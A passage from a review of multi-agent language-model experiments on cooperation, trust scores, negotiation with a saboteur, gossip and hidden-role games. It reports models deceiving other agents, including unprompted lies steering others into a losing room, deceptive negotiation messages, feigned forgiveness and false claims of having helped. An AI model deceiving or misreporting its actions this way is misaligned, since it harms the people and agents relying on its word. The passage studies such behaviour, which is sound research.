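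GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before it had seen any other player's choices. When El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other line-ups that included GPT-4o, it did this in 8 of 13 games with one line-up and 4 of 14 with the other. In one of these games, every player had announced "stag", but GPT-4o reasoned that the differences in capitalisation might indicate uncertainty.

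El Mir and colleagues describe the two responses to betrayal as stable types of model. This description fits Mixtral and Qwen but fits other models less well. GPT-4o counts as quick to defect in groups of four, but it switched permanently in fewer than half its games in groups of five and six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently in all 17 of its games in groups of four, but in 8 of 14 in groups of six.

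### Who can talk to whom

In games without an adversarial agent, the same researchers also restricted whose words each agent could see. In a ring, each agent sees the words of its two neighbours. In a star, a central agent sees every word and the others see only the central agent's. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents hunted stag.

| Arrangement | Agents told about it | Agents not told |
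|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Agents in a ring cooperated perfectly when they didn't know they were missing information, so missing information can't explain why cooperation collapsed among agents who did know. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that agents who know start to worry about what the unseen players intend.

The prompts encouraged that worry. Agents told about the arrangement were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and then asked, "Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompts for the other agents did not include the number of players or the past actions of players they couldn't see. Leaving out the number may itself affect cooperation. When everyone could see everything, all four agents hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds if the prompt gave the number, and in 100 per cent if it didn't. An experiment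 that disclosed the arrangement and changed nothing else would show how much of the collapse comes from disclosure.

No agent lied in these games, and the agents were largely right to be cautious because the others were cautious too. In the ring, agents who knew about the arrangement hunted stag 35 per cent of the time. If their choices were independent, the chance that three others would all hunt stag was about 4 per cent, so hare was the right choice for each agent.

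In the star network, an adversarial agent's position made more difference than its presence. Without one, agents hunted stag 24 per cent of the time. With one at the centre, the others did so 13 per cent of the time, and with one at the edge, 28 per cent.

### Corrupted reports in a public transcript

Agents may also fail to coordinate because something goes wrong between their decision and its execution. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to five copies of the same model play a Stag Hunt in which the hunt succeeds if at least a set number of agents choose stag. Agents who choose stag each receive 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while those who choose hare always receive 2. Agents speak in turn, each giving an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason.

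The researchers' program secretly reverses the choices of some agents. If a corrupted agent chooses stag, the program plays hare instead and records "hare" in the transcript, with a new reason written to match.

In the main setting, the hunt succeeds if at least three of the five agents choose stag. If all five choose stag and the program reverses the choices of two corrupted agents, three stag choices remain and the hunt succeeds. If it reverses three, only two remain and the hunt fails. In general, a unanimous choice of stag fails when the number of corrupted agents exceeds the group size minus the number of hunters needed.

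The hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one corrupted agent and 12 per cent with four. Had the agents' original choices been counted instead, the rates would have been 97 and 78 per cent. Most of the drop therefore comes from counting the reversed choices, as Liu and colleagues emphasise. The recalculated rates still reflect the agents' reactions to earlier reversed reports, so they don't show how the agents would have played without any corruption.

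A corrupted report misstates what the agent chose but correctly states the action that counts. A listener who believes the transcript is therefore right about what happened, so the experiment doesn't quite test lying. The honest agents still did badly, averaging 1.70 with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four, when hunting hare would have guaranteed them 2. They seem to have kept hunting stag for too long, perhaps partly because the prompt told them that their goal was to help the group coordinate on the best outcome.

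Honest agents were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the reports in the transcript were of stag than when none were. A simple rule that picks stag when the share of stag reports is high enough to make it worthwhile matched 83 per cent of their choices. Giving more weight to speakers whose past reports had matched the outcome raised this only to 85 per cent, so there is little sign that agents kept track of which speakers to rely on.

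### What stated confidence adds

A confidence score could help a listener if speakers were less confident when their reports were less reliable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the program keeps the original score when it reverses a report. An agent that was 90 per cent confident in choosing stag then appears 90 per cent confident in choosing hare, so the listener can't tell from the score that the report was reversed.

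Liu and colleagues checked whether honest agents' confidence matched how often their choices fitted the group's outcome. The average gap ranged from about 3 percentage points for ERNIE 5.0 to 12 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, a small gap doesn't mean that a listener could use the scores to decide which reports to doubt. The study grouped agents by average confidence, so an agent that always said 0.9 and was right nine times in ten would have no gap, even though its wrong reports would have the same score as its right ones.

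The experiment didn't test whether confidence influences listeners. That would require showing different listeners the same report with different scores attached.

### Alliances in a longer game

These games last ten rounds at most and have one outcome that is best for the group. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer game modelled on the board game Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, and the first to reach its own wins. Players see only their own territories and the ones next to them. On each turn a player can hold one private negotiation of up to eight messages, but nothing enforces the deals.

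Agents won 22.2 per cent of games when they could negotiate normally, and 12.3 per cent when the researchers excluded them from negotiations that the others could still hold. Exclusion put agents at a clear disadvantage, but one player's win is another's loss, so this doesn't show that talk benefits the four players as a group.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was more deceptive in negotiation than a mixed pool of six models, but more reliable afterwards. It sent a deceptive message in 31 per cent of negotiations, compared with 20 per cent for the pool, and kept 78 per cent of its agreements, compared with 70 per cent. The deception figures are less certain than those for agreements kept, because a language model inferred deception from the agents' private reasoning. Human players kept 65 per cent of their agreements, but there was no private reasoning from which to infer how often they deceived.

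Agents prompted to deceive won more often, but they had little or no advantage over agents told to negotiate harder. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted agents to deceive where necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent and the win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. The other players, which ran on the same pool of models, evidently remained willing to deal with them. Agents told to bargain harder had a win rate of 30.9 per cent, as did agents told to seek more military support from opponents.

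Longer games also give agents time to rebuild an alliance after a betrayal, which the Stag Hunt players rarely managed. In one game, its ally Blue betrayed a player called Yellow, who pretended to forgive Blue and used Blue's support for several more turns before betraying Blue and winning on turn 17. Yellow's messages alone would have looked like restored trust, because the pretense was visible only in its private reasoning.

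## Experiments on how agents rate and use each other's trustworthiness

The diners in Shi and colleagues' experiments rated one another every round, but the prompt for the final order did not include the ratings. In Sarker and colleagues' repeated negotiation, an agent carries only trust scores from one game to the next, so what it learned about the others can affect its decisions in later games only through those scores.

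### A negotiation with one saboteur

Five parties negotiate over a project, such as a permit scheme for kerbside freight hubs. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. In each round, one party proposes a complete deal and the others vote. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. Each party privately scores deals out of 100 and prefers no deal to one that scores below its threshold. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the negotiation ends without one.

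One party is adversarial and does best if the talks fail. Its instructions give it an ordinary public identity with plausible priorities, but also a secret threshold above 100 that no deal can reach.

In the main setting, the four honest parties are two deal-makers and two hard bargainers. Deal-makers are prompted to take a deal that clears their threshold and includes one or two of their top options, while hard bargainers are prompted to reject, by default, a deal that barely clears the threshold. A second setting has one hard bargainer and three deal-makers. The same parties go through 20 negotiations in a row, each over a different project. Sarker and colleagues ran this series ten times under each condition.

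Every negotiation has between seven and ten deals that all four honest parties could accept, and they can pass one without the adversary's support. But if the adversary rejects a deal, one more rejection makes it fail. A hard bargainer that has identified the adversary should therefore see that its own vote is decisive and that holding out may leave everyone with nothing.

### Three ways to form a score

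After each negotiation, every agent reads the full transcript and updates its trust in each of the others, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods.

In the count-based method, the model counts good and bad events, and a program turns the counts into a score using the earlier formula for promises kept and broken. The program first scales each negotiation's counts to add up to 1. Three good events and one bad one become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a new partner a score of (0.75 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 0.58. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every negotiation.

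In the rubric method, the model calculates five measures of behaviour and decides how much weight to give each. One measure is how often a party cast one of the votes against a deal that failed because of exactly two rejections. Another is how often the party's votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the free-judgement method, the model picks its own criteria.

The rubric and free-judgement methods each produce a signal between 0 and 1 for the latest negotiation. The model then takes a moving average:

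new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × new signal.

If trust is 0.5 and the new signal is 0.1, the updated score is 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. A second signal of 0.1 lowers it to about 0.30. A party with a score of 0.9 would still have 0.66 after one such negotiation, so a party with a good record takes longer to fall to a low score.

### Spotting the adversary

An agent counts as detecting the adversary if it scores the adversary lower than every honest party. An agent ranking the four others at random would succeed a quarter of the time. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast detected the adversary in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, depending on the model and method.

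Which model detected the adversary more often depended on the method. With free judgement, Gemini detected it about 98 per cent of the time and Grok 75 to 89 per cent. With the rubric, Grok detected it 96 to 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 74 to 77 per cent. With the count-based method, both detected it 89 to 96 per cent of the time.

Detection depends only on the ranking of the scores, which were often mild. Under the count-based method, honest parties ended at 0.75 to 0.80, while the adversary stayed at 0.42 to 0.51, close to a stranger's score. The agents reported many good events for honest parties but few bad ones for the adversary.

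Sarker and colleagues don't test why, but the reason may lie in their instructions. Under the counting rules, events such as broken commitments and unexplained reversals are bad, but firmness, rejections and unmet demands are not bad in themselves. The adversary is also instructed to keep its words and votes consistent with its public identity. If it gives the same plausible objection every time, it does nothing that counts against it under the rules.

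The rubric has the opposite weakness, because several of its measures penalise rejection whatever the motive. When Gemini agents used it, only 27 to 30 per cent of their votes on deals from distrusted proposers were on the adversary's deals. Most of the others were on deals from honest agents who bargained hard.

### Scores that agents do not act on

Some agents received their scores with a definition but no advice on using them. Here, no method significantly raised agreement above the level of agents without scores. Other agents also received advice that a tolerable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best available, that waiting for a distrusted blocker may leave them worse off than settling, and that a proposer should not pursue a vote it can't win.

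The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, using the count-based method wherever the scores were real.

| What the honest agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores, no guidance | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Guidance, all scores fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
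| Guidance, random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Real scores, no guidance | 45.5 | 35.5 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Guidance, with the scores from the row above | 49.0 | 66.0 | – | – |
| Guidance, with scores formed under guidance | 50.5 | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 |

Guidance might help agents form better scores as well as use them better. To separate the two effects, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66.0 per cent, nearly as high as when guided agents formed their own scores. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreement lost when agents use existing scores poorly. The gap here is at least 30.5 percentage points, since another instruction might work better.

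The figure comes from the most favourable comparison, though. In that setting, unguided agents with scores did worse than agents without scores, who reached 45.5 per cent. Compared with the agents without scores, the gain is 20.5 points. In the main setting, the same comparison gave a gain of only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance.

The fixed and random scores test whether the guidance works without any real information about the others. Fixed scores lowered agreement by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four columns. Random scores changed it by −3 to +10 points, none of them significant. The scores therefore have to be informative for the guidance to work. Still, Grok agents with random scores reached 55.5 per cent agreement with one hard bargainer, so real scores beat random ones by 13 points there.

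The guidance also fits this game closely. It nearly describes the adversary, since it refers to a party that keeps blocking deals the others could accept and whose vote uses up the one rejection a deal can survive. The results show that Grok agents had useful information they weren't using, but the same advice might do harm in a group where the persistent objector has a good reason to object.

### Why the more accurate rater gained less

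With free judgement, Gemini identified the adversary more reliably than Grok, but its agreement rate never rose significantly in the main setting. In the second setting, its largest gain was 16 points, compared with Grok's 23.

When Gemini agents had trust scores in the main setting, about 90 per cent of their failed negotiations were near misses, in which an honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but one hard bargainer joined the adversary in rejecting it. For Grok the share was at most 48 per cent. Across both models, the hard bargainer casting the deciding rejection had usually identified the adversary, but in its private reasoning it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the adversary's rejection made its own vote decisive.

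Gemini agents also ignored or overrode their trust scores more often, in 74 to 94 per cent of these deciding rejections, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok agents. Guidance made Grok agents distinguish more sharply between trusted and distrusted proposers when voting, but it hardly changed how Gemini agents voted.

The role instructions may explain part of this. They tell hard bargainers to accept a barely tolerable deal only if there is strong evidence that the other parties can't offer more. One Gemini agent's reasoning began, "As a hard bargainer, I must reject this". If Gemini follows its assigned role more literally than Grok does, it would benefit less from trust scores, no matter how accurate they were.

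The layout of the prompt may also matter. During voting, the prompt repeats only the voter's trust in the proposer. This directs attention to whether the offer is sincere, although knowing who else will reject it is more useful. Proposers see all their trust scores at once, and they made better use of them. Without trust scores, at most 13 per cent of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues examined aimed to pass without the adversary's vote. The share was 19 to 37 per cent with scores, and 41 to 52 per cent with both scores and guidance.

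In a further test with Grok, better detection also failed to increase agreement. Agents that started with a trust of 0.1 instead of 0.9 detected the adversary 14 percentage points more often, but the agreement rates were about the same, at 51.5 and 53.5 per cent.

The gap may be narrower for models that compromise readily. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a reasoning version of GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of negotiations without trust scores, so they had little to gain from the scores.

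### Relying on a partner when the odds are known

An agent in the negotiation has to infer how reliable the others are and decide what to do about it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) states the odds, which makes that decision easier to evaluate. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with one or more simulated partners and decides three times whether to rely on them, check them, help them or do the work some other way. The partners send no persuasive messages, so the benchmark tests how models rely on a track record, not whether they believe what a partner says.

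In one scenario, the partner does a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and then a large job of type X. At each type, the partner is either good, succeeding 90 per cent of the time, or weak, succeeding 30 per cent of the time. It has a 70 per cent chance of starting out good at each type, independently of the other. The model can delegate a job for free or pay for a backup that guarantees success. After the first job, a software change has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or weak with equal odds.

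Suppose the first job succeeds. The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, and the possible reset then lowers it to 0.725. The final job would succeed with probability

0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735.

A failure on that job costs 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18. The backup costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job shouldn't affect the decision.

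Chu and Huang count a decision as correct if it has the lowest expected cost over all the remaining stages, so they don't have to ask the model how much it trusts its partner. The table shows the share of correct decisions for seven models, along with their opening choices in 74 scenarios where they could pay to test a partner first. Testing was the best choice in 42 of these scenarios and was not worth its price in the other 32.

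| Model | Correct decisions | Needless tests (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 8 |

Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance in these opening choices. The models bought a test in 48 per cent of the cases where they should have skipped it, and skipped a worthwhile one in 7 per cent. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. The prompt's offer of a test may have contributed, since a model could take it as a hint to buy one.

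A model can adjust its trust in the right direction after new evidence and still rely on its partner too little. In one scenario, the model picks a contract for a partner whose first job has passed or failed a quality check. The ordinary contract is best after a pass, and a costlier contract that rewards performance is best after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Checking only whether their trust fell after the failure would not have revealed this error.

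Some models also overlooked what they could learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more up front but showed which partner was reliable. Sonnet took the cheaper move in 14 of them. But in seven matched scenarios where it could buy the same kind of information through an explicit audit, it did so every time.

Chu and Huang don't separately measure whether reliance recovers after errors, and three decisions leave little time for it to fall and recover. The nearest evidence comes from 36 pairs of prepared histories. The two histories in a pair differ in what the model has seen or in how the partner behaves. In five pairs, the difference should not change the decision, as when the partner fails at Y and the next job is X. Five of the seven models got all five pairs right, and the other two got four. The models mostly avoided distrusting a partner on one task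 because it had failed at another, but this doesn't show whether they would rely on a partner for X again after it failed at X and then succeeded at it several times.

In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability that each partner was good, much as Sarker and colleagues gave agents their scores. GPT-6 Luna corrected four wrong decisions but made three new mistakes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five. Accurate information about a partner was again not enough to ensure a good decision. But GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect record suggests that not all language models have this difficulty, at least when the prompt states every probability and cost.

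### Learning about strangers from gossip

An agent that never meets the same partner twice can't build its own record of a partner's behavior. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study whether public gossip can replace that record. In their main game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient then broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones ranging from approving to critical. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient, with a new partner who may have read the gossip.

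Suppose everyone helps partners with a clean record and refuses the rest, and recipients report truthfully. A donor that helps pays c now and receives b in the next round. If a payoff one round later is worth a fraction γ of the same payoff today, helping is worthwhile when

γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

If a donor gives up 2 to provide help worth 5, for instance, the next round has to count for at least 40 per cent as much as this one. Zhu and colleagues used a γ of 0.99, so a good reputation was valuable. But gossip is cheap talk, so donors may also ignore it, and then no donor gains by helping.

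The table shows how often donors helped in games without a known last round.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased helping for every model. The averages for the last three models are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points over five runs. Errors this large would occur if some groups settled into helping and others into refusing, both of which are stable outcomes in theory.

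The models seem to have cooperated for different reasons. When agents know which round is the last, concern for their reputation gives them no reason to help, and most of the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models refused to help in such games, even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping, so gossip must affect them in some way other than by making a good reputation profitable. Reading messages that praise generosity may encourage them to be more generous.

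Zhu and colleagues tested false gossip by adding two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely criticised the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared reports with their own experience and helped the colluders less. If an agent has always helped and reads a report that it refused, it knows the report is false and has reason to doubt the accuser's other reports.

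But the ordinary agents could earn more than the colluders even if they helped one another much less than before, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much cooperation remained.

In another variation, donors could also report on their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models kept helping and reported honestly. Weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which lowered their own earnings in the long run.

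Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 reduced cooperation sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two digits. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. A single digit leaves out reasons that a sentence can include, such as that a donor refused because the recipient had itself been selfish. This is a reason to be cautious about reducing a partner's history to a number, as the negotiation scores do.

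### Whether speaking style changes the scores

A trust score should reflect what a partner says and does, but it might also reflect how the partner talks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested this in Werewolf, the hidden-role game covered in the next section. They saved 30 seven-player games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one speaker's messages reworded. Some versions used simpler or richer language, and others were blunter or friendlier. They used an automatic check that each rewrite kept the original game content.

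The model doesn't always answer the same prompt in the same way, so replaying a day without any rewording changed 14 to 16 per cent of the other players' votes and moved scores by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much rewording added to this variation. Over 4,335 replays, it added at most about 0.01 points to the change in scores, with confidence intervals within 0.03 points of zero. Simpler and richer language each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but no effect on votes remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

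This measure of trust can miss a small shift in one direction because it averages the size of changes, ignoring whether scores rise or fall. Suppose replaying a day raises one listener's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2, an average change of 2. If friendlier wording then lowers both scores by 1, the changes become +1 and −3, and the average is still 2. Li and colleagues looked at direction in an exploratory analysis and found that friendly wording lowered village players' trust in the speaker by 0.08 points. Even if that result is real, it is too small to matter in practice.

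The finding covers a limited range of styles. Li and colleagues left out hedged wording because it would also change how certain the speaker sounded, and indirect wording because the rewrites usually lost the meaning. All the players ran on the same DeepSeek model. Listeners in Werewolf also have plenty of other evidence, such as votes and claims about roles, so style might matter more in a first conversation with a stranger.

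### Stated beliefs and money sent

If a model's answers about trust predicted its behavior, researchers could ask it a few questions instead of running a simulation. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using the Trust Game. The first player receives 10 dollars and sends any part of it to a second player, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The amount sent is a standard measure of trust because the first player depends on the second player's goodwill to get anything back.

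Mannekote and colleagues asked three open models how characteristics such as age or education affect trust. The same models then took the first player's part while role-playing 50 invented people. For each characteristic, the researchers compared the predicted ranking of groups with their ranking by how much money they sent. The table gives the median correlation over nine characteristics, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and −1 means the order is reversed.

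| What the researchers asked about | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent in the game | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't reliably improve the predictions, and the wording of the question could reverse the result. When Mannekote and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B about age and trust in general, its ranking was the exact reverse of how it later played, but the ranking matched its play perfectly when they asked about dollars.

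These correlations are rough. When a characteristic has two groups, such as whether someone is a US citizen, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and dividing 50 people into groups leaves few in each. The models are also old. But the same problem appeared in other parts of the study. Forecasts of how a particular character would play tended to get worse over more rounds. Adding the model's own stated beliefs to the role-playing prompt improved consistency for some models, while imposing different beliefs tended to reduce it.

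The study concerns beliefs about types of people, so it doesn't directly test whether an agent acts on its trust in a particular partner. Sarker and colleagues' negotiators acted on such trust to some extent. When a deal cleared their threshold, they accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often from a trusted proposer than from a distrusted one.

### What a trust score measures

When Sarker and colleagues let agents choose their own criteria in the main setting, the agents reported giving 73 to 77 per cent of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. Gemini and Grok reported giving at most about 3 per cent to obstruction, although the adversary's only aim was to obstruct.

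With free judgement and guidance, the weight on consistency led Grok's hard bargainers to rate the adversary higher than Grok's deal-makers did, with average scores of 0.56 and 0.31. The agents' private notes suggest that hard bargainers often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability, while deal-makers took it as unwillingness to cooperate. Both readings are reasonable, because the adversary could be trusted to reject a deal but not to help reach one. Shi and colleagues' scale had the same ambiguity, which explains how trust could rise among diners whose payoffs stayed the same.

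The scores in Li and colleagues' games don't all measure the same thing. A village player gives a high score to someone it believes is on its side, but a werewolf's score measures how sure it is of its guess about the other player's identity. A werewolf therefore always gives its fellow werewolf a 10. Averaging scores over all players would mix trust with confidence. Li and colleagues avoid this by using only the village players' scores when they study how trust affects politeness.

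A trust score is therefore an agent's summary of another's past conduct, and its meaning depends on the definition in the prompt and on the rating agent's own role. Whether the score is accurate is a separate question from whether the agent acts on it, as the near misses in the negotiation show. Both would be easier to check if experimenters asked for the probability that a party will accept a deal meeting all its stated conditions, rather than how trustworthy the party is. They could check the answer against the next vote on such a deal, and a proposer could use the number directly when deciding whose support to seek.

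## Hidden-role games

In Werewolf, two or three players are secretly werewolves and the rest belong to the village. Each night the werewolves, who know one another, kill a village player. Each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the village players. Some village players have special powers. A seer learns one player's role each night, and a doctor protects one player from attack. Mafia and Among Us work similarly, although Among Us adds a map and tasks for the honest players.

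### Lying because the role requires it

A werewolf that admits its role will usually lose. Because the experimenters assign that role, a werewolf's lies are evidence of how well a model can deceive, but not of whether it tends to deceive when nobody has asked it to.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) looked for that tendency in a game without a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room, 1 point each to two agents that share, and nothing to a larger group. The fourth is a "death room", and an agent that enters it loses a point. One agent is told which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

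The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of games, under a broad definition of deception that includes saying nothing. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its games. When the prompt told all four agents that one of them knew, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. All eight could presumably play a werewolf passably, so their skill in that role would have been a poor predictor of these differences.

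### An early sign that lying outpaces detection

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) used a similar hidden-role game with ten agents, three of them traitors. The prompts told traitors to deceive and the seven "faithful" agents to communicate honestly. Each of three models played ten games, playing all ten agents in each game.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor |
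|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

Curvo concludes that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detecting it. But the two columns largely measure the same thing, because traitors survive when faithful agents vote for somebody else. The results could mean that GPT-4o's traitors lied well or that its faithful agents were easy to fool.

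After the first night, a faithful agent has eight others to choose from, three of them traitors, so a random vote names a traitor 37.5 per cent of the time. Agents that couldn't tell who was lying would score near that figure. GPT-4o's faithful agents named a traitor only 10 per cent of the time, so something was leading them to vote for one another. The traitors' accusations are the most likely cause, as all three traitors voted together.

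Persuasive traitors and gullible listeners would still produce the same number. Pairing GPT-4o traitors with DeepSeek faithful agents, and DeepSeek traitors with GPT-4o faithful agents, would separate the two effects. Three models and thirty games are also too few to establish a trend, and Curvo describes the results as preliminary.

### What a win rate mixes together

Win rates combine lying and detection in the same way, and they also depend heavily on the rules and on luck. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), two werewolves faced six village players. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the village won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The werewolves' lead may reflect weak detection, the rules or luck as well as successful deception.

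Suppose, though, that nobody speaks, nobody has special powers, and the village exiles a random player every day. The first exile is a werewolf with probability 2/7. Working through the remaining days, the village goes on to win with probability 7/15 if it was and 2/15 if it wasn't. The village's overall chance is therefore

2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35 ≈ 0.23.

The werewolves would win 77 per cent of games without lying. The comparison is rough, because the real games had a seer, a doctor and days on which no majority formed, but it shows that a 70 per cent win rate needn't reflect any skill at lying.

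Individual decisions get lost too. A village player who correctly identifies a werewolf can still lose because everyone else votes for the wrong person.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) tests deception by having an outside model look for the liars. GPT-4o agents played 35 games of Mafia, and GPT-4-Turbo then tried to identify the mafia from transcripts that left out the roles. It was less accurate than it was on games between people, which Kao takes as a sign of better deception. But its accuracy also depends on the innocent players. If GPT-4o's innocent players write much like its mafia, or ask fewer awkward questions than people do, the mafia will be hard to find even if they lie badly.

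### Scoring individual statements

Agarwal and colleagues also scored every statement. After an agent speaks, it privately marks its statement as honest or deceptive. The other players then say whether they think the statement was deceptive and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. Scoring each statement is the main attraction of their method, because a werewolf's clever lie still counts even if the werewolf later loses.

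When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker had marked it that way about 72 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as high precision, but flagging statements at random would have been right almost as often, because speakers marked 69 per cent of all statements as deceptive. Overall, 52 per cent of the listeners' judgements were correct, fewer than if they had called every statement deceptive.

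The speakers' labels are also strange. Villagers without special powers marked 107 of their 150 statements (71 per cent) as deceptive, nearly the same share as the werewolves' 56 of 74 (76 per cent). The villagers apparently counted ordinary caution, such as keeping a suspicion to themselves, as deception. The abstract gives a much lower rate for werewolves, 31 per cent of turns, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. For both reasons, its method is more useful than its deception rates.

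In a much larger study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every role. Gemini, as an outside judge, sorted the deceptive statements into types.

| Type | Example | Share of deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | being vague about what one saw | 91.2% |
| Falsification | inventing an alibi | 2.2% |
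| Concealment | leaving out a nearby killing | 0.7% |
| Unclassified or missing | – | 6.0% |

None of the types predicted whether the impostors, the game's equivalent of werewolves, would win. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training discourages outright falsehood but not vagueness. Llama 3.2 may also be vague whatever its role, since equivocation dominated among honest crewmates as well as impostors, and 98 per cent of all statements were suggestions or instructions, along the lines of "Let's all check Electrical next."

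Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which the paper interprets as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

The tiny share for concealment probably reflects who did the labelling, since someone reading a statement usually doesn't know what the speaker has left out. When Agarwal and colleagues asked speakers to classify their own deceptions, omission was the most common type, at 129 of 284. Invention was uncommon in both studies, with fabrication making up only 28 of those 284.

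Neither kind of label deals well with honest mistakes. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) handled these by checking claims against a record of the game. Its agents see images of a map with ten rooms, and one player in six is an impostor. A language model extracts claims such as "I was in the storage room", and a program compares them with the recorded movements. Over 270 games with three recent models, even the best model got 15.1 per cent of its checkable claims about location wrong. Five of the six players had no reason to lie about where they had been, so many of the false claims were probably mistakes. A judge that treated every false claim about location as a lie would accuse many innocent players.

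Yuan and colleagues also traced the basis of each accusation. In 45.0 per cent of cases the accuser had seen something relevant, and in 43.4 per cent the accuser was relying on what another player had said at the same meeting. The remaining 11.5 per cent had neither basis. Two accusations against the same player may therefore rest on one witness's account, and a listener that counts them as independent will become too confident in the accusation.

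### How an accusation changes a listener's beliefs

Accusing another player affects trust considerably, whereas rewording a speaker's messages made almost no difference in the Werewolf experiment in the previous section. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of accusations.

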